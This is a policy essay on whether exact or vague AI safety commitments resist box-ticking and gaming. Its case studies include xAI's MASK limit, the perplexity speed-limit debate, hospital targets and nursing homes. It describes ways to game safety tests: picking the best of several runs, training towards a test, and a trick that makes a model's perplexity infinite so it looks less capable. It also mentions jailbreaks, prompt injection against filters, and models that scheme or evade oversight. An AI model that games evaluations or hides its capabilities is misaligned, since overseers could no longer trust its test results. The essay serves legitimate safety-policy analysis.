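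A commenter who otherwise defended the filters granted that Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks was not well justified if attackers could find jailbreaks for themselves. This is the best evidence of box-ticking in this episode. If staff judge the filters by their resistance to universal jailbreaks, they can improve their results without making a skilled attacker's task much harder. But Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise. For them, 40 hours of specialist work is a substantial barrier, particularly if the company then blocks the jailbreak. These figures date from February 2026 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the filters Anthropic runs now.

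### Thirty-one standards or a thousand rules

The Anthropic examples come from one company and mostly from one witness. Nursing homes offer a broader comparison, because Australia and the United States regulated them with very different texts. In 1987, Australia introduced 31 broad standards, which officials had negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One required a homelike environment, and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. Most American inspectors had to check more than a thousand federal and state rules.

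Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, recall expecting Australia's nursing home standards to be too vague for inspectors to apply consistently. To test this, their team sent an experienced nurse into each of 50 sampled homes alongside the government's inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors separately rated the home on every standard, using a three-point scale. Their total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes.

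American inspectors were much less consistent. State and federal teams visited 20 Wisconsin homes about a month apart and agreed on only 8 per cent of the faults they recorded. In 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, two teams visited at the same time and agreed on 58 per cent. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arrived a day after the first and found twice as many faults overall, but repeated only a quarter of the first team's citations.

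These figures are not directly comparable because the Australian ones include cases where both sides agreed that a home had met a standard, while the American ones count only faults that at least one team recorded. The Braithwaites answer that Australian raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. American inspectors also had more ways to disagree, since two could record the same neglect under different rules. The Braithwaites accept this but blame the number of rules, and a home that gets two different verdicts has reason to complain whatever the cause.

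A result from within the United States strengthens their case. Pairs of professionals in Wisconsin rated nine nursing homes on just 11 criteria, with an average reliability of 0.78. Americans could therefore rate homes fairly consistently with a short list.

The Braithwaites' team also watched 103 inspections in the two countries. Braithwaite and Braithwaite quote a remark about American homes that describes box-ticking: "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, managers could raise the count by wheeling in residents who were asleep.

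American inspectors ticked boxes as well. At the end of a visit, they wrote up the worst problems and then marked the remaining rules as met without reading them. One team thought a home's food was so bad that it didn't have time to check it properly, so it marked every dietary rule as met and left the food to a dietician, who came two weeks later and found many of the rules broken. In a trial in New York, the protocol called only for checking a patient's chart to assess bedsore treatment. When an inspector discovered poor treatment by watching the care instead, evaluators counted this as an error.

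Australian nursing home inspectors had few enough standards to discuss each one as a team. They wrote down the evidence for and against each rating and had to explain it to the home's managers. They also relied heavily on what residents told them, which managers found harder to prepare for than a check of documents. The managers knew what the standards meant, since 93 per cent of directors of nursing had attended a course on them. Broad wording worked there with the help of outside inspectors who had to give reasons and who talked to the people the standards protected. AI developers that interpret their own frameworks have no close equivalent to these inspectors.

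Consistent inspectors can still be wrong. American rules required a systematic check on how staff gave out medicines, and inspectors often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors had no such rule and missed these problems, and the Braithwaites thought Australia should adopt some of the American checks. *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), an earlier report on the same research, found very strong support for the consistency of the ratings but could offer only limited tests of their accuracy. This matters for AI because people may not notice a dangerous ability in a model until they run a test designed to reveal it, and staff told only to keep the model safe might never run that test.

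The comparison also confuses precision with length. An inspector with a thousand rules has to skip most of them, however precisely they are worded. AI safety frameworks typically have only a handful of thresholds, so the staff who apply them are unlikely to be overloaded in the same way.

### Testing the wording alone

In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) tried to isolate the effect of wording. They asked people to edit a document, giving some of them general instructions and others detailed ones. They also varied whether the instructions appealed to good faith and whether anyone monitored the work, which made eight combinations. They measured how well people followed the instructions separately from how well they did the job.

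The researchers made predictions similar to the box-ticking argument. They expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to strengthen people's commitment when combined with an appeal to good faith. They found that people performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones in a task like editing, where people need information and guidance.

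People who argue that precise wording encourages box-ticking tend to overlook this benefit. People often do a job badly because they don't know what a good result looks like, and exact wording can make that clear. But the participants had no rivals to beat and no product to release, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use instructions than of how a company behaves when safety is expensive.

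### Box-ticking without a list

People can also comply superficially without a checklist. The US Civil Rights Act banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. In a 1992 article, the sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that employers therefore had to decide what the law meant and how to measure compliance. Their responses varied, and according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, some gained acceptance and spread to other employers because they succeeded as symbols of effort. An employer could point to a grievance procedure, for example, without showing that it treated anyone more fairly.

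Under an exact rule, people may tick the boxes that a regulator has drawn up. Under the broad wording of the Civil Rights Act, employers drew up their own boxes and could choose ones that were easy to tick. A company that writes its own safety framework can do the same. Edelman's work shows that vague wording does not prevent box-ticking. It does not show that a more exact law would have reduced discrimination, since all these employers were responding to the same broad law.

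The loss of a British military aircraft is harder for defenders of flexibility to explain, because it happened under the kind of system that many of them favour. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the British military introduced a safety-case regime in 2002. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The people who write one have to think about what could go wrong and show that they have dealt with it, because they have no fixed list to work through. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he would offer governments something similar for AI, modelled on US drug regulation, in which developers could choose how to argue that their risks are low.

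On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the official inquiry. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He concluded that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An exact rule about a particular hazard might have made someone look for it, but only if whoever wrote the rule had already thought of that hazard.

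Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", which would be short, easy to understand and written in-house. Karnofsky draws a similar distinction between safety cases and Anthropic's Risk Reports. People write a safety case to show that they have met a standard, so they know the conclusion before they begin, whereas a Risk Report is supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it turns out to be. The threat of a pause no longer gives the people writing Risk Reports an incentive to conclude that the risk is low, but they still have one whenever the company has a model ready to sell.

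### What makes people serve the purpose

People are much more likely to serve the purpose of a requirement if they believe the danger is real. The team behind the Nimrod safety case thought the aircraft was already safe, so it had little reason to search hard for faults, however its instructions were worded. Staff at an AI company could easily come to think the same way after releasing several models without a disaster.

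It also depends on whether somebody else can judge the work behind the documents. Karnofsky admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy's text does not force a company to produce good Risk Reports or Roadmaps, and that flexibility to do the right thing brings "flexibility to do nothing". He relies on companies employing some people who take the work seriously, and on outsiders comparing what different companies publish. He doubts that exact commitments would do much for a company without such employees, since he expects it to abandon the commitments once they became inconvenient. That is plausible for voluntary promises, but where an inspector or a court enforces the text, an exact requirement can make a company run a test it would rather skip.

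*Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a British government paper, found that most regulatory systems combine goals and rules, and that there is little systematic evidence on which approach works better. Anthropic's misuse filters suggest one sensible combination, in which a company states the result exactly and lets its staff choose the method. Many AI safety commitments leave both the result and the method open. For example, when OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, its engineers can choose the safeguards but have no exact result to aim for.

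## Do exact thresholds get gamed?

An exact target gives engineers a result to aim for, but they may focus on the number and forget the danger it is supposed to measure. This can happen through habit or misplaced diligence, whereas gaming comes from an incentive. AI developers have a large incentive to game a test whenever its score decides whether they can release a model.

### How a measure goes bad

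In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure tied to rewards. For example, universities can learn a lot about applicants from exam results until schools start teaching only what is on the exam.

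An AI developer can pass a test that it ought to fail in three ways.

A developer can train its model towards the test. If engineers know what kind of question the testers will ask, they can train the model on similar questions, and its score will improve more than its behaviour does. They may do this by accident, since training data often contains material that resembles popular tests.

A developer can game an exact threshold by running several tests and reporting the best result. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and its score also depends on how testers phrase their questions and which version of the model they use. Reporting the best result will therefore make the model look safer than it is.

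A developer can game an exact threshold by interpreting test results in its own favor. Somebody usually has to decide what the scores mean, and a person who wants to release the model can find reasons to discount a bad score.

Choosing among results can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it lies on fewer than 50 per cent of a set of test questions. The model's true rate is 52 per cent, so it should fail. But each test has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, which means that about two-thirds of results fall within 3 points of the true rate. The model passes whenever the error takes its score more than 2 points below the true rate, which happens about 25 per cent of the time.

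Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and reports the lowest score. The model fails only if it fails all five, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. It therefore passes about 76 per cent of the time, although nobody has falsified a result or moved the limit.

A more exact promise would close most of this gap. If the developer had to commit in advance to averaging the five scores, the errors would partly cancel out and the standard deviation would fall to about 1.3 points. The model would then pass only about 7 per cent of the time, while a model with a true rate of 48 per cent would pass about 93 per cent of the time. Real tests often reuse the same questions, so their errors are not fully independent, and both picking the best score and averaging have less effect.

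### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, one of the few developers with numerical limits, set one for lying in August 2025. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate be "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK test. This was its only numerical limit for the risk that people lose control of a model.

MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first give the model a reason to lie, for example by telling it to promote a zoo before a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. They then ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Dodging a question doesn't count as lying under this definition, so a model could pass while honestly answering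 far fewer than half the questions.

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model, without mentioning the limit. xAI had tested the final version before release, and it released the model anyway. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the score, because the training taught the model to answer every request that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited. It also argued that the score raised no serious concerns because xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, although it acknowledged elsewhere in the card that they could.

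The limit had no exception for coding models. But xAI had also written that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A generous reader could apply that clause here, though xAI did not invoke it. Because the exact limit came with this loosely worded exception, it is harder to say for certain that xAI broke its promise.

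In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 in two versions. The one that reasons before answering scored 49 per cent on MASK, and the one that answers directly scored 46 per cent. Grok 4, the company's main model when it set the limit, had scored 43 per cent, so it needed no improvement to meet the limit. A developer that writes its own limits can choose ones it already meets, but these documents don't show why xAI chose this one.

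A score of 49 per cent against a limit of 50 is not evidence of gaming, though it looks suspicious. With 1,000 questions, chance produces a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a model could easily score 49 per cent with a true rate slightly above the limit or well below it. xAI said it had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this reduced how often the model lied. Both versions of Grok 4.1 still did worse than Grok 4, which is not what you would expect if the company had trained hard towards the test.

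xAI's other numerical limit shows how much can depend on details that a number leaves out. The company promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but did not say whether this applied when users tried to trick the model. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests in an ordinary test and 20 per cent when testers added an attack known as prompt injection. A request that gets past the filter is not necessarily answered, since the model may still refuse, so these figures do not show a breach. They do show that a developer could pass or fail the same limit depending on which test it chose.

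Mistakes can have a similar effect. When xAI published the Grok 4.1 results, it disclosed that some of its earlier tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had accidentally used only the English questions from a multilingual set. Outsiders could not have learned this from the published scores.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both limits and the clause about benefits. SB 53 took effect two days later, so the limits were about to carry legal weight. Six months after that, xAI removed them. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the company promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable. It refers to "risk tiers" without saying what they are, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The text sets minimum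 frequencies for some reviews but no numerical limit on what a model may do. xAI does not explain the change. It borrows some of the new terms from a European code of practice, so the rewrite may have had more to do with European law than with the old limits.

The limit on lying was a poor measure of the risk it was supposed to control. MASK tests whether a model will say something false when its instructions pressure it to, which has little to do with whether it would resist human control. A model with hidden aims might answer every question honestly, and xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Removing the limit may therefore have reduced safety very little.

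But the 50 per cent limit also let anyone see that a score of 71.9 per cent exceeded it and ask xAI to explain. If a future Grok model gets the same score, xAI can call the risk acceptable and release the model without contradicting its new framework.

The case is also weaker evidence of gaming than it first appears. xAI published a failing score for Grok Code Fast 1 and released the model anyway, without manipulating the test. A developer that feels free to ignore its own limit doesn't need to game it, so the problem here is enforcement.

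### Pressure on the people who decide

Under Anthropic's old RSP, Karnofsky felt pressure to lean toward finding that the company's models had not crossed two high thresholds, one for help with weapons and one for automating AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that declaring a model over either threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little visible good. He also felt pressure to find that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

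He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, so he is describing a temptation, and he gives no example of anyone giving in to it. He also has an interest in showing that the policy he helped replace had bad effects. Still, people rarely volunteer that they felt commercial pressure when making safety judgments, and you would expect the pressure he describes given the stakes.

At a lower threshold, by contrast, Anthropic resolved its doubt in favour of caution. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Caution was easier at this threshold because crossing it meant using safeguards the company had already built, whereas crossing a higher one would have meant stopping.

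Vaguer thresholds would not have relieved the pressure Karnofsky describes. Anthropic described the higher thresholds in words, so staff had no single score to push down. They had to decide what the words meant and whether a model fitted them, and he still felt the pressure.

Judgment can also go wrong when no single decision is under obvious pressure. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an Anthropic model, Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision to release it under ASL-3. But he thought the process behind the decision was "breaking down" and not on track to reliably get the right answer for a more capable model.

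### A speed limit for AI

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had an unusually public argument about whether developers could game a shared limit on AI capabilities. The argument was about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and developers reward good results. Perplexity measures only what the model learned in pretraining. Testers take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model that predicts better has lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain,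 on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also included OpenAI's figures, despite what they would reveal to competitors. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture progress made after pretraining.

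Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they backed an exact measure, perplexity, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen if they didn't.

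Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using a broad capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first, even if no developer cheated. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which also had similar losses, to reinforcement learning.

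Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, at almost no cost. A developer facing a limit on capability has an incentive to make its model look worse than it is, the opposite of the incentive created by a limit on dishonesty, as in xAI's case.

His third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore make models more dangerous even if developers obeyed it exactly.

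Two days before Kaplan's reply, three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave an example of how a company might cheat (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The company could build an extremely capable model that gives no probability to any word containing the letter Z. A single such word in the test would then make the model's perplexity infinite. Anyone checking would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones are probably possible. A company might also change how it splits text into fragments, or train its model to predict several words at a time, and it might be unclear whether the company was gaming the limit or just doing research.

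Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and developers to improve the standard over time. They also consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a concrete measure. An exact threshold can have serious loopholes and still be harder to evade than an imprecise commitment that relies on somebody's opinion of an argument.

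Kaplan's remedy was to track, alongside loss, a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网. He works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which proposed the limit, but his objections apply equally to both companies' models, and Pachocki had already conceded one of them.

### English hospitals and ambulances

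English health care has a much longer record of exact targets than AI does. From 2001, the government publicly rated each hospital and ambulance trust with up to three stars, based largely on numerical targets, and managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Ambulance crews had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

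Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by early 2004.

They also found gaming. Inspectors discovered that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their records to make some late responses appear to have taken less than eight minutes. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their waiting times. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, because the wait was timed only from when the patient came in.

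Ambulance trusts had an exact eight-minute limit for life-threatening calls, but they differed widely in which calls they counted as life-threatening. Fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls qualified in some trusts, and more than half did in others. Trusts also started the clock at different moments. The limit therefore only looked exact, and some of the room for gaming came from what officials had left undefined. They could have removed some of that room by defining the terms more tightly, but a promise to arrive "promptly" would have added to it.

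In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for signs that the four-hour target had led hospitals to neglect unmeasured work or to improve their figures without improving care. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

The two studies can be reconciled. Bevan and Hood collected examples of gaming, which could be genuine even if gaming was too rare to explain most of the improvement. Kelman and Friedman looked for damage across hospitals, and their statistics could miss practices that were rare or left little trace. Together, the studies suggest that people will game exact targets, but that the targets can still do more good than harm.

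This is only partly reassuring for AI developers. The government set the hospital targets, and outside inspectors checked the trusts' records. Hospitals also treated millions of patients, so a few falsified times made little difference overall. But a developer might test a dangerous capability only a few times before release, and one false pass could put a dangerous model into use.

### Would vaguer wording help?

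Defenders of imprecise commitments are right that people game numbers, but it does not follow that vague wording would stop them.

Vague wording gives some protection against training towards the test, because engineers cannot prepare a model for a test they cannot predict. But under most safety frameworks the developer chooses the tests, so its engineers can know them even if the public does not. Vague wording also makes it easier for the developer to pick favourable results, since it has not promised to run a fixed number of tests or to count a particular one. And a developer that has promised "acceptable" risk can explain away a bad score with less embarrassment than one that has promised a score below 50 per cent.

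Vaguer wording makes more sense when no available test tracks the danger, as with xAI's use of MASK. A numerical limit then gives false reassurance, and a developer would be more honest to state its aim in words and admit that it can't yet measure success. Someone other than the developer still needs to judge whether the promise has been kept.

Where a useful test does exist, a developer can make it harder to game by keeping the questions secret, so that engineers cannot train on them. The developer's promise can still be exact if it names the limit and the organisation that holds the questions. Bevan and Hood favoured a similar approach for hospitals, with measurement that managers could not fully predict and more in-person inspection. However, outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are any good.

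A developer can also use several measures, as Kaplan suggests, but without a rule for combining them it can emphasise whichever result it likes best. A strict rule, however, can reject acceptable models. In the invented example, requiring a model to pass all five tests would let through the model with a true rate of 52 per cent only about once in a thousand attempts, but it would also reject a model with a true rate of 48 per cent about three-quarters of the time. Developers that often had to hold back acceptable models would have a strong reason to weaken the rule.

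Independent testers address the incentive to game thresholds most directly, because they do not profit from the release. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of its AI research done by AI.

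METR has already done some of this work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind them.

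## Do exact commitments fix immature science in place?

METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what their evidence meant, which is common in a field where most tests are only a few years old. Some developers conclude that it is too early to make exact promises, which might commit them to the wrong test or safeguard.

Suppose a developer promises in 2023 to add strong safeguards once a model scores 80 per cent on a written biology exam. Two years later, researchers discover that exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help someone in a laboratory. The developer can keep using a test it no longer trusts, or drop the test and be accused of backing out. A promise to act once a model "becomes dangerous" would have avoided this problem, but nobody could have known in advance when it would apply.

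The argument works only if early promises are both often wrong and hard to correct. There is good evidence that they are often wrong, but much less that the companies that made them find them hard to correct.

### When it pays to wait

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice between a rule and a standard mainly as a question of when to gather information about the right conduct. Lawmakers who write a rule have to work out the right conduct before anyone acts. If they write a standard, people have to work it out when they decide what to do, and a court has to work it out again when it judges them. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less work to use.

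Rules make more economic sense when the same situation comes up often. A government can study a road once and post a speed limit that millions of drivers follow, but it would waste money researching a detailed rule for a situation that might arise once in a decade. Rules also make it easier to find out what the law requires, so people are more likely to comply.

Kaplow separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A developer could make a simple promise in advance, such as never to release a model that outsiders have not tested. It could also wait until a model is ready and then write a safety plan hundreds of pages long.

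His analysis gives some support to developers who want to wait. Only about a dozen companies have safety frameworks, and each releases a few major models a year, so any rule would apply only rarely. They can also learn far more by testing a finished model than by guessing about one that doesn't exist yet.

But a standard works well only if somebody applies it properly later. A court can do this after an ordinary accident by compensating the victims and showing others what to avoid, but it cannot do much after a catastrophe. A developer that interprets its own framework also knows far better than outsiders what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost to justify doing less.

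### Google DeepMind's defence

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, and some readers complained that it contained no commitments. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), who worked on the framework, agreed in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had none, explaining that "the science is in early stages and best practices will need to evolve". They cared more about whether the company did the work than whether it had committed to it, and pointed out that it had tested its Gemini 1.5 model for dangerous capabilities and published the results.

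This answer alarmed one commenter. The framework called for DeepMind to write a response plan once a model passed its early-warning tests, which the commenter thought amounted to promising to do something unspecified. They asked what DeepMind would need to learn before it could make commitments, since otherwise it could keep calling the science too young indefinitely. They also argued that immature science is a better reason not to build dangerous systems than to build them without commitments.

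The question about timing was fair, and DeepMind partly answered it by publishing a second version less than six months later. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that this version made it much clearer which safeguards the company expected to use at each level of danger. They believe the framework helped Google start work on safeguards well before it needed them, such as probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse and required complex changes across Google's systems. They don't mention any case in which the added detail tied them to a bad method, but they were describing their own work and might have left one out.

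The current version, from April 2026, still leaves much of the response open. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may soon become dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the danger is and writes a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, DeepMind may change the alert threshold instead. The company is firmer about models that have reached the dangerous level. It must have a safety case for them, and an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before a full public release.

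DeepMind is vaguest about one of the newest risks. It added a threshold for models that understand their situation and evade oversight so well that it "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this definition "notably vague" and says readers can't tell which tests would decide whether a model meets it. If immature science excuses vague wording anywhere, it does so here. But the review also considers this arguably the most important of the new thresholds to get right.

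### Anthropic and the California bill

Anthropic made a similar argument about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state could have sued developers whose protocols fell short, even if no harm had occurred.

In a letter dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) described such protocols as "wet clay" and warned that an overly prescriptive law risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the first RSP but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also thought it impractical to describe every safety test in reproducible detail before starting to train a model, since training can take months.

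Anthropic proposed that developers publish their protocols without the state dictating their contents. The state could still act against a developer that lied about its protocol or failed to carry it out, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic wanted to replace rules with a standard that courts would apply after harm occurred. This would let developers use what they had learned in the meantime. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer can pay, so the threat of liability would be too weak to make the developer account for the full harm.

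Anthropic did want more precision in some parts of the bill. It complained that the bill gave a proposed state agency a "broad yet vague" mandate. It also wanted a "more objective and predictable threshold" for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, and suggested spending of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It is reasonable to define a spending threshold more exactly than safeguards, because measuring spending is much easier than telling whether a safeguard works. But a company would also benefit from knowing exactly when the law applied to it while staying free to decide how to comply.

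Lawmakers then amended the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote in August that the amended bill could meaningfully reduce serious risks, but the company still had concerns about prescriptive state guidance. The governor vetoed the bill in September. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, it praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

The letter is a better argument against detailed laws than against detailed company promises. A legislature may take years to correct a bad requirement, while a company can rewrite its own policy in weeks. Anthropic's proposal depended on companies writing their own protocols and learning from them.

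Schuett and colleagues agree that regulators are poorly placed to write detailed rules, but think regulators are better at judging what companies do. They recommend close supervision, which Anthropic's proposal leaves out, since the state would not intervene in the content of protocols until something went badly wrong.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from testing its own models. It says its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it expected. The main example is its doubts about biology when it activated ASL-3, a position it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, but that did not show the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were little help, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

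One large trial shows why such questions are hard to settle. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

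Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had AI. The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent of that group), as did five without it (6.6 per cent).

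So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step than in the group without AI. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made no difference or more than doubled people's chances.

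The models available in mid-2025 were also well behind the best of December 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to the current danger. The researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

Results were very different for biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, although it made no clear difference on one long virology test. If a developer had promised to act when AI significantly helped novices, the computer tasks would have required it to act, but the central laboratory tasks would not. This is good evidence that an exact promise can depend on the wrong test, but a vague promise would have let the developer choose between the two studies.

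Two equally exact commitments can also differ in how cautious they are when the evidence is weak, depending on where they put the burden of proof. Suppose a developer promised to add safeguards if the laboratory trial found a significant benefit from AI. If AI really doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed this about 64 per cent of the time. If the developer had instead promised to keep its safeguards until a trial ruled out a doubling of the success rate, it would have had to keep them, because the trial's margin of error included effects of up to 2.62 times.

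Anthropic had described its biology threshold in words, so exact wording did not cause the ambiguity in its case. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reports that critics had worried that loosely defined thresholds in safety frameworks would not reliably trigger safeguards, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had crossed them. Pistillo also quotes British government guidance recommending thresholds on which several observers with the same information would agree. Better tests would have made Anthropic's decision easier, but a clearer statement of how much help to a novice was too much might also have done so.

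### Thresholds that did not last

Developers have often changed which abilities they watch for. GovAI notes that Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy and merged two thresholds for automating AI research into one. Google DeepMind's first framework had a separate category for autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, but the current one does not. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, although later OpenAI models showed signs of this ability.

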